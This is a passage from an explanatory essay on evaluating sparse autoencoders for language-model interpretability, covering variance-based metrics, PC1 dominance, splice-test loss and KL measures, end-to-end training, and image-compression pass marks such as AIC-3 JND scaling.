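They then split the error into two parts, one along PC1 and one in all the other directions, which they call content. The parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the total. The variance splits in the same way. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

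$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs copied PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. Leaving out that term gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked.

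Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, an SNR of about 34 dB. But PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so the dominance factor is roughly 890 (1/0.00112). Outside PC1, the SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained, an SNR of about 5 dB.

The first figure means little, because a much simpler code nearly matches it. A code that sends only one number per token, the activation's exact position along PC1, would explain 99.888% of Qwen's variance, for an SNR of 29.5 dB, but carry no information about the other 3,583 dimensions. The SAE's 64 active features raise the explained variance by only 0.07 percentage points, and all of the SAE's success at describing content lies in that gain.

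The table gives results for six of the models on 200,000 test tokens.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Total SNR | Content SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 34.3 dB | 4.8 dB |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 23.5 dB | 8.5 dB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 20.8 dB | 5.9 dB |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 20.7 dB | 6.4 dB |
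| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 13.3 dB | 6.8 dB |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 11.8 dB | 6.6 dB |

Qwen has the best total FVU but the worst content score, while the two Gemma models have the worst total FVU but better content scores than Qwen, Llama and Pythia-1.4B. Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari's warning about changing the content applies even more strongly to SAEs, because most of the variation in total FVU here comes from the models, not the dictionaries.

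Total FVU can change greatly with text length, even for a single SAE. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M and found that total FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token texts to 11.9% on 2,049-token texts, even though content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. The total rose because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts, so massive activations contribute less to the variance.

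The SAEs learned a good deal about the content, even with a content FVU of 20% or 30%. Delisle and Tan compared them with PCA codes that also used 64 numbers outside PC1, chosen separately for each token. On GPT-2, PCA left 36% of the content variance unexplained and the SAE left 14%. On Qwen, PCA left 47% and the SAE left 32%. However, the usual score greatly overstates how much the SAEs learned about the content.

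The aircraft study's explained variance of 0.9978 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Delisle and Tan found the problem in image models too. In the widely used DINOv2-base, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance in patch activations. If PC1's share were similar in the aircraft activations, the missing 0.22% would equal nearly 6% of the variance outside PC1. Readers can't tell whether the loss is that large without knowing PC1's share.

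### Features that only look important

To find which of an SAE's features a network relies on most, researchers often set one feature to zero in the reconstruction and measure how much the network's next-token prediction loss rises. They rank a feature as important if zeroing it raises the loss a lot.

If the ranking reflects the network, the most important features should reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if the other SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models showed much the same pattern.

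This happens because an SAE can reconstruct a single strong direction in many ways. In two dimensions, for example, a massive activation of (100, 0) can be reconstructed by one feature pointing along (1, 0) at strength 100. It can also be reconstructed by two features pointing along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, because their second components cancel. In hundreds of dimensions there are infinitely many such combinations, and TopK equally allows any of them that uses at most 64 features, so different seeds lead to different combinations.

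Setting one of the two features to zero leaves (50, −87), which has a large sideways component that the original activation lacked. The network's predictions get worse, so the feature looks important. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1, leaving the copy of PC1 intact. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking a cancellation that the SAE had created.

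The features that jointly reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of each dictionary, and the distortion mostly affects the first 150 or so places in the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, important features were slightly more likely to recur. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers remove a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another of its typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but still only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Even so, people usually choose features to study from the top of the ranking.

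The sparsity penalty helps here. In the two-dimensional example, the pair of features needs a total strength of 200, while the single aligned feature needs 100, so a penalty on strengths favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan trained standard SAEs (ReLU with the penalty), 95–100% of the top 50 recurred in every model they tried. Adding a mild penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or content FVU.

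Two other popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, had unstable rankings similar to TopK's, at least with the JumpReLU training schedule used for the comparison. Results for a fourth design, the gated SAE, varied from model to model. Changing the type of SAE only helps with the ranking, though. Total FVU still understates the content error for any SAE that reconstructs PC1 well, because the dominance factor depends on the activations. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with the added penalty still had a total FVU of 0.5% and a content FVU of 14%.

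### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the SAE's output. The network still receives the massive activations it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

In the models with unstable rankings, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU fell in every model, by 34% for Qwen and by 1–5% for the others. The increase in prediction loss from running the network on the SAEs' reconstructions also shrank, by 44% for Qwen and by up to 11% for the others. Part of the reason is that an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 when it reconstructs a massive activation, which leaves almost none for the content.

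Bypass uses one more number per token, so a fair comparison has to count it. With 63 features plus the PC1 number, it kept almost all of its advantage on Qwen and between two-thirds and four-fifths of it on three other models.

Even after bypass, GPT-2's SAEs leave 14% of the content unexplained and Qwen's leave 22%. Across whole dictionaries, the share of features that recur hardly changed in most models, so researchers who retrain an SAE should still expect many of its features to differ.

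People with a trained SAE can exclude the features that point partly along PC1 from the ranking, without retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 1–4% of the features. Of the 50 most important features that remained, 77.5–96% recurred. The filtered selection was also more useful for changing the network's behaviour. Editing five features to switch a sentence's verb between "is" and "are" never worked with Pythia-1.4B's original top features, but it worked 32% of the time with the filtered ones. The success rate rose less in GPT-2 (from 0% to 9%) and Qwen (from 0% to 4%).

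### Where the problem is small

Both Gemma-2 models had stable rankings from the start, with about 90% of the top 50 features recurring, but their dominance factors of 3 to 5 still make total FVU look considerably better than content FVU. Depth also matters. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recur without correction.

In some models, leaving out the first token of each text is nearly enough. This reduces PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, the share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations.

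Many published dictionaries also avoid most of the problem because of how their makers prepare the data. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is typically 2–5% higher than total FVU, although it is over 50% higher at one middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length. For one of them, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 1.03 with that rescaling and 10.9 on the original activations.

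Other published dictionaries leave out extreme activations. Qwen Scope's makers removed them from the training data without giving the exact cutoff. On all tokens, one of its SAEs had a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than always returning the average activation. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with unusually large norms, its FVU was 24%. The lower figure fairly describes how the SAE treats ordinary tokens, but anyone who uses the SAE on complete texts will also encounter the excluded activations.

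For image models, adding registers can help. These are extra tokens where the network can put its massive activations instead of in the image patches. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, PC1's share of the variance was 4% instead of 96%. The total FVU of SAEs trained on it rose from 1.3% to 43%, while content FVU rose only from 34% to 44%. Someone who looked only at explained variance would conclude that the SAEs had become much worse.

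### Choosing which error to report

The measures can miss different errors. Suppose activations have two entries, the first always 100 or −100 and the second always 3 or −3, with every combination of signs equally common. The table gives scores for three reconstructions of (100, 3), assuming the SAE treats the other activations the same way.

| Copy of (100, 3) | Squared error | Cosine similarity | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
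|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 9 | 0.9996 | 0.09% | 100% |
| (97, 3) | 9 | 1.0000 | 0.09% | 0% |
| (50, 1.5) | 2,502 | 1.0000 | 25% | 25% |

Raw squared error and total FVU give the same score to a copy that loses the second entry completely and one that is slightly wrong about the first. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the activation and its copy, so it doesn't penalize the copy that is half the proper length. It is also close to 1 whenever the vectors share a large component. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which a few "rogue" dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between language model activations.

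Content FVU, which excludes the dominant direction (PC1), is the most informative of the four measures and the best choice if there is room for only one. But it can't detect errors along PC1, and those errors affect the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 part of Qwen's activations with its average value, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. It is therefore better to report both content FVU and total FVU, along with PC1's share of the variance, so that readers can also work out the error along PC1. The report should also state L0, the layer, the length of the texts, any tokens left out, and whether the figures refer to the original or rescaled activations. PSNR adds nothing for activations, and raw squared error is useful only for comparing SAEs on identical data.

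Reporting both total and content FVU matters most when they disagree. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that strong directions no longer dominate the training. On Qwen, whitening made total FVU 2.4 times as high but reduced content FVU by 39%, and the network made better predictions from the whitened SAE's reconstructions than from the ordinary SAE's. A researcher choosing by total FVU would have picked the worse SAE. On GPT-2, however, whitening slightly reduced content FVU but made the network's predictions slightly worse. Removing PC1 takes the largest distortion out of the score, but the remaining squared error still gives equal weight to directions that the network may use very differently.

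## Testing the reconstruction inside the model

An SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show which directions the network uses, but researchers can replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much the network's predictions worsen. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calls the resulting increase in loss the primary evaluation metric for SAEs.

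### Running the splice test

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0 nats.

The splice test compares the model's loss on the same held-out text in two runs. The first uses the unmodified model. In the second, the researcher replaces each activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it, then runs the remaining layers as usual. If the loss is 0.3 nats higher in the second run, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens has fallen to e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74%, of its original value.

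The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss large changes elsewhere. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives 40% to Canberra, 50% to Sydney and 10% to Melbourne. With the copy spliced in, it gives 40% to Canberra, 10% to Sydney and 50% to Melbourne. The splice cost is zero, although the model's favourite answer has changed. Wes Gurnee made this point in a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, and preferred the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distributions:

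$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the original model and $Q(t)$ is its probability after the splice. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the Australian example, it is 0.64 nats.

If the next tokens were random draws from the model's own predictions, the average increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction would equal the average KL divergence. On real text the two can move in opposite directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions improved the model's predictions of the correct token, so splicing them in lowered the loss. Yet at 64 active features its KL divergence was more than four times that of a TopK SAE, and its normalised squared error was 0.24 against 0.13. The paper attributes the improved predictions to the SAE removing parts of the activation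 that are irrelevant to the prediction, which sharpens the output. That could be useful, but it takes the spliced model further from the original model, which interpretability researchers want to understand.

An SAE may not need to preserve every probability. One commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that shifts among wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain, but granted that they could matter if the model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong. The loss may therefore miss changes that matter, while the KL divergence may count changes that don't, which is a reason to report both.

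### Loss recovered

A splice cost in nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers rescale it. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) gives the usual recipe, which adds a third run with the activations at the chosen layer set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, the spliced loss is 3.3, and the loss after deletion is 12. The loss recovered is 8.7/9, or 97%, even though splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.3 nats.

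The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Its loss of 12 nats is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Against that baseline, even an SAE that raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 would score 89%. If the third run used a less damaging replacement that gave a loss of 6, the SAE that raised the loss by 0.3 nats would score 90% rather than 97%, with no change in the SAE.

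Deletion also does more damage in some places than in others. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, and zeroing it erases everything the model has computed so far. Gao and colleagues warn that this lets even a very poor account of the model's behaviour score well. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) rescales the KL divergence in the same way, using one minus the ratio of the spliced divergence to the divergence after deletion, and so has the same problem. Papers that report loss recovered should also give the three losses, because readers can't calculate from the percentage alone how much splicing raises the loss.

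### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues propose a different scale, the training compute a model would need to reach the spliced model's loss from scratch. For their 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, this was only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%.

The figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. As an illustration, suppose that the loss of some family of models follows

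$$L = 1.7 + a\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $a$ is a constant, and 1.7 nats is a floor that no amount of compute can beat. If splicing raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3, the distance above the floor grows from 1.3 to 1.6, and the equivalent compute is (1.3/1.6)<sup>1/0.15</sup>, or 25% of the original. For a stronger model whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3, it is only 1%. An equal splice cost is therefore a much heavier loss for a better model, which neither nats nor loss recovered would reveal.

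The conversion needs a scaling curve for similar models, measured on the same text, and most people who train SAEs don't have one. It is also sensitive to the floor. If the floor in the illustration were 1.5 instead of 1.7, the stronger model would keep 4% of its compute rather than 1%. A spliced GPT-4 also has all of the original's weights and a damaged signal at one layer, so it may make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same average loss. The 10% is best read as a sign that the damage was large, not as the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains.

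### Why equal errors do unequal harm

A Taylor expansion shows what the splice test measures that squared error can't. Write $e$ for the reconstruction error, so that the copy is $x - e$. For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(x-e) - L(x) \approx -\,g^{\top}e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}He$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction at the original activation. The matrix $H$ holds the curvature, or how quickly those slopes change. The first term can be positive or negative, so it partly cancels over many tokens if the errors are unrelated to the gradient, but the second term usually does not.

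The formula quantifies the toy example from the first section. If the gradient is zero, an error of squared length 0.04 raises the loss by 1 nat in a direction with a curvature of 50, but by 0.01 nats in a direction with a curvature of 0.5. $g$ and $H$ need not be related to how much the activations vary in a given direction.

The KL divergence has a neater expansion. It is zero when there is no error and can't go lower, so it has no slope there, and only the curvature term is left:

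$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}Fe$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. The resulting quantity is in effect a squared error whose weights come from the network.

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses the same mathematics to predict which image distortions people will see. The Fisher matrix of a model of human vision defines a distance measure that varies from image to image. The directions it weights most and least are the model's predictions of the most and least visible distortions, which experimenters can then show to people. SAE researchers don't have to approximate the observer as image researchers do, because their observer is the network itself, and anyone with its weights can compute its derivatives exactly.

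The expansions hold only for small errors, but an SAE that misses 14% to 33% of an activation's content makes large ones. That is a good reason to run the splice as well as compute the weights.

Squared error can rank SAEs that differ only in dictionary size by how much the model's loss rises when their reconstructions are spliced in, but it is a weaker guide to choosing between designs. When Gao and colleagues fixed L0 and varied only dictionary size, squared error and the rise in loss followed a clean power law. However, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs with the same squared error, and the power law no longer held when the number of active features changed after training.

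In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried building the weights in before training. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, they computed the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's and averaged them across 1,000 short prompts. They then ranked directions at the earlier layer by how strongly each affects the final layer, and called the top 1,536 "live" and the other 768 "quiet".

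Noroozi and colleagues deleted the quiet directions, the third with the least average influence, without using an SAE. Loss recovered was 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, compared with 97–99% for ordinary reconstructions from their SAEs. So the quiet directions still held information that the predictions needed. When they added the exact quiet part back to an SAE's reconstruction of the live part, the score rose to 99%. They caution that a direction with little influence on average may matter in particular contexts.

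Other designs use derivatives for each activation instead of one average. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, at the same dictionary size and sparsity, SAEs explain more of the model's output if they use gradients when choosing active features. It also reports that human reviewers found these features no harder to interpret.

### When explained variance rises and the model does worse

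*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a small research log by Obi Ohagwu from February 2026, gives a clear example of explained variance and spliced loss ranking two SAEs in opposite order. Ohagwu trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, on 10 million tokens each. With 8 active features, explained variance was 81% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, but splicing raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76%. The larger model had both the higher explained variance and the larger percentage increase in loss at all six sparsity levels tested, from 8 to 256 active features.

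The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance of the smaller model's, so its squared error, though nearly four times as large, was a smaller fraction of the variance. The log's figures also imply that a single direction held between 85% and 92% of the variance in the larger model and at most about half in the smaller one. This is the inflation that the dominance factor describes. Cosine similarity and the length of the error relative to the activation, which don't divide by the variance, were both worse for the larger model's reconstructions, as was the loss.

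The log doesn't contain enough evidence to conclude that bigger models are harder to summarise. The confidence intervals for the two models overlapped at 8 active features, and there was only one training run per setting. The larger SAEs were probably also undertrained, since a smaller share of their features ever became active. To check, Ohagwu retrained the SAEs with 32 active features on ten times as much data.

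| Mid-layer SAE, 32 active features | Rise in loss after 10M training tokens | Rise in loss after 100M training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 27% | 10% |
| Pythia-410M | 29% | 8% |

The order reversed, so at this sparsity the larger model's disadvantage was at least partly due to too little training. The log has no matching check for the larger model at 8 features, where the gap had been widest. For the smaller model at 8 features, five times as much data halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, while explained variance rose from 81% to 86%. Explained variance alone would have made a large improvement in the model's predictions look modest.

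(Ohagwu's own score is 2 minus the ratio of the spliced loss to the original loss. The earlier example, with losses of 3.0 and 3.3, gets 90% on this score and 97% on the usual one, so the two are not interchangeable.)

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If directions differ so much in importance, the direction of an SAE's errors matters. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text, comparing the SAE's reconstruction of each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. Both have the same squared error, so any difference in the model's predictions must come from the direction of the error.

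The SAE's copies did much more harm than the random points. Their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution across tokens had shifted, so a few disastrous tokens were not responsible. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it was not caused by related errors building up over many tokens. It also remained after a correction for the SAE's tendency to produce copies that are too short. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, which are only one contribution to the residual stream, the ratio was lower, at 0.9 to 1.7.

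Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful. Readers of the post offered less worrying explanations. One was that a random direction in a 768-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to everything the later layers respond to, so the network may filter it out as noise. An SAE's error is built from feature directions, so it would change directions the network uses even if the SAE had learned exactly the right features. Gurnee found this plausible but incomplete. When 500 random errors were tried on the same activation, some SAE copies did about as much harm as the random errors and others did far more, whereas the explanation seemed to predict that SAE copies would always be among the most harmful.

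Another suggestion was that the comparison was unfair because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random error wastes most of its length on directions that hardly matter. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic errors. They took two activations unrelated to the one under test, subtracted one from the other, and used the difference as the direction:

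$$d = x_1 - x_2$$

In one version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations from other text, and in the other they were artificial activations with the same mean and covariances. Earlier experiments had moved from the original activation toward another one. Lee and Heimersheim objected that this subtracts part of the original, and found that such directions do more damage on average.

Most of the excess disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the artificial mixtures had almost the same KL divergence for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. They also relied mainly on averages, which can't show why some individual copies are much worse than others.

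They then rescaled each error to lengths between 0 and 101 (two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average) and plotted the KL divergence. For ordinary SAEs, the curve was flat at first, a plateau discussed in the next section, and then rose roughly in a straight line. It stayed close to the curve for the artificial mixtures throughout. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a similar result from a different test, which moved an activation step by step toward a target. The output changed fastest at about step 41 on average when the target was a real activation, at about the same point when it was an SAE's copy of one, and at about step 52 when it was random. The copies still showed a small systematic shift, which the paper takes as a sign of some lost information.

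"Pathological" therefore seems too strong, at least for GPT-2's middle layers. But a good codec's errors should do less harm than a realistic random disturbance of the same size. JPEG puts its errors where the eye will hardly notice them, whereas these SAEs seem to spread theirs over the directions in which activations normally vary, including ones the network is sensitive to. This is about what one would expect from training on squared error. Gurnee's original figures still matter in practice, because estimating the harm from the error's length, as if its direction were random, gives a result several times too low.

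### Training on the output

The obvious remedy is to train SAEs to reduce the harm their reconstructions do to the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) insert the SAE into the network during training. They keep the network's weights fixed and train the SAE to minimize a sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence between the network's final predictions with and without the SAE. The training loss has no term for how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

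The table gives splice costs in nats for GPT-2 small, whose original loss on the test text was 3.14. L0 is in brackets.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end with later-layer terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active features to keep the increase in loss from splicing in its reconstruction to about 0.14 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use part of their code to represent patterns in the data that the network makes little use of.

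An SAE can reproduce the right output through different computations from those the original network uses. For example, it might learn a feature that triggers a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose. Two results suggested this was happening. Later-layer activations were much further from the originals with end-to-end SAEs than with an ordinary SAE, and two SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different features. Many sets of features can apparently produce the same predictions, and they can't all be the ones the network uses.

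The last column of the table shows the proposed fix, which adds a penalty for squared error at every later layer. This encourages the computation to stay near its original path as well as reach the same result. These SAEs kept most of the gain and were about as consistent between seeds as ordinary ones. Automated scoring rated their features at least as easy to interpret. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In a later version, Braun and colleagues added tests of subject-verb agreement, but the results were inconclusive.

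Lee and Heimersheim also ran their stretching experiment on end-to-end SAEs. The KL divergence stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Up to that length, these SAEs' errors lie in directions that barely affect the network, much as a good image codec puts its errors where viewers barely notice them. Lee and Heimersheim were surprised to find that pushing activations along end-to-end features affected the output no more than pushing along ordinary SAE features, even though splicing in end-to-end SAEs degrades the output less.

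Part of the gain may come from correcting a simple fault rather than from learning better features. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and used a mixture of squared error and KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 20–50%, and mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training, except in the sparsest setting. Other corrections gave similar improvements, but combining them added little. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE was enough to achieve more than half of the benefit. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on squared error share a fault that is easy to correct. If so, much of the increase in loss doesn't reflect missing content, and removing it wouldn't necessarily make the summary more informative. On SAEBench, a set of tests of what SAEs are useful for, the fine-tuned SAEs did better on some tests and worse on others.

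Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adjusted the language model to suit a fixed SAE. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss caused by splicing in the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it took 12 hours to reach a loss that end-to-end training reached in 243. However, the resulting splice cost is measured on the altered model, so it is weaker evidence about the original.

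Their work also shows that loss rises quickly as more SAEs are spliced in. Studying how features at different layers interact may require several SAEs at once, and the increase in loss measured at one layer is a poor guide to an analysis of that kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, three SAEs together gave a loss of 3.55 nats. Five gave almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. With the adjusted model, the loss with three SAEs fell to 2.45 nats.

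### What the splice test can't detect

Because the splice cost is an average over many tokens, it can hide rare failures. If splicing adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in a thousand and nothing on the rest, the splice cost is 0.005 nats. With the losses of 3.0 and 12 from the earlier example, the loss recovered would be 99.94%. Yet the correct answer would be about 150 times less likely on those rare tokens, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about. Gurnee's single-activation tests suggest that real SAE errors are uneven in this way. Gurnee also found that tokens with unusually large gaps at one layer tended to have them at other layers, but saw no obvious pattern in what those tokens were and no correlation with how common they are. The upper percentiles of the KL divergence are therefore worth reporting alongside the mean, and the worst cases are worth examining.

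The result also depends on the test data. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that takes both images and text. On held-out data similar to the SAEs' training data, which were mostly image captions with simple instructions, loss recovered was comparable to that of SAEs for language models. On multiple-choice benchmarks, splicing in the reconstruction at the image tokens alone lowered accuracy only slightly. Splicing it in at every token lowered accuracy to near chance and left the model unable to give coherent answers, a failure that loss recovered on the held-out data had not revealed. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the benchmark questions were too different from the training data.

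Even with suitable text and a full set of percentiles, the test only covers information that the model uses while predicting that text. Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's activations that an ordinary SAE reconstructed faithfully but an end-to-end SAE with later-layer terms did not, because the direction had little effect on the output. Leaving it out is sensible if the goal is to explain the predictions. But a model's activations might also record whether a certain password has appeared, and the model might use that record only when a later request calls for it. On test text with no such request, an SAE could discard the record and the test would show no effect.

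## Setting a pass mark like visually lossless

The splice test measures how much an SAE's reconstructions change a model's predictions, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. A well-known pass mark in image compression is "visually lossless", which means people can't tell the compressed picture from the original under stated viewing conditions. That standard is based on experiments with human viewers, so applying it to activations requires choosing who or what replaces the viewers.

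### The flicker test

One standard procedure is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation — Part 2* (2015), known as AIC-2. In its flicker test, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, an observer sees the original picture beside a version that alternates between the original and the compressed copy, often eight times a second, so any visible difference appears as flicker. The observer has to pick the version that doesn't flicker.

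An observer who sees no flicker has to guess, and will be right half the time. So if half of the observers see the flicker and the rest guess, 75% of answers will be correct. A distortion that produces this result is one just noticeable difference (JND).

*Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which viewers were about twice as sensitive to compression when the original and the compressed copy alternated in the same place, producing flicker, as when the two were shown as still pictures side by side. A copy can therefore pass the side-by-side test and fail the flicker test. *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality* (Allison, Brunnström and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a single definition may not be appropriate, and proposes several levels of visually lossless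 quality, each tied to the test used to establish it.

AIC-2 gives only a yes or no, so it can't rank two copies that both pass. It also doesn't help people who need a higher or lower pass mark. Sneyers, Jenadeleh and Saupe (2025), in *AIC-3 and HDR image quality assessment*, point out that somewhat lower fidelity is acceptable in many applications, while an editor who plans to adjust a picture's colours may need more.

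### Measuring distortion in JNDs

The JPEG committee's newer method, AIC-3, puts distortions on a continuous scale. People struggle to compare compressed copies close to the threshold, so AIC-3 makes the errors easier to see and then corrects for this. It doubles the size of the pictures, doubles the difference between each pixel of the copy and the original, and alternates the copy with the original ten times a second. Observers see two copies of the same original, each flickering against it, and choose the one that flickers more. Engineers call this a triplet comparison. Observers can answer "not sure", which counts as half a vote for each copy.

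To turn the votes into a scale, the analysis assumes that the perceived distortion of each copy varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve. If one copy is $\Delta$ JNDs worse than the other, the probability that an observer picks it out is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(0.6745\,\Delta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant makes the probability exactly 75% at 1 JND. It is 63% at 0.5 JND, 91% at 2 and 98% at 3. A computer then finds the set of distortions that makes all the observed votes most likely. Observers also compare some of the copies without zoom, amplification or automatic flicker, using a button to switch to the original. These plain comparisons let the analysis convert the boosted scores back to ordinary viewing.

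Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, tried the method on five pictures. They compressed each one with five codecs at ten levels, aiming for distortions from 0.25 to 2.5 JND, and collected about 440,000 responses from online workers. They kept 615 of the 1,166 batches of boosted comparisons and 260 of the 494 plain ones. They discarded the rest because workers gave wrong answers to more than 30% of the easiest questions, which asked them to tell the original from its most distorted copy.

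Boosting roughly doubled the scores, so a copy at 0.5 JND in plain viewing scored about 1 JND with boosting. This made the scale about twice as precise. Plain comparisons would need about four times as many answers to be as precise, because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But the conversion from boosted to plain scores depended on the picture and the codec, so Testolina and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of the 25 combinations. They place AIC-2's threshold between the boosted and plain thresholds, at roughly 0.5 to 1 JND on the plain scale.

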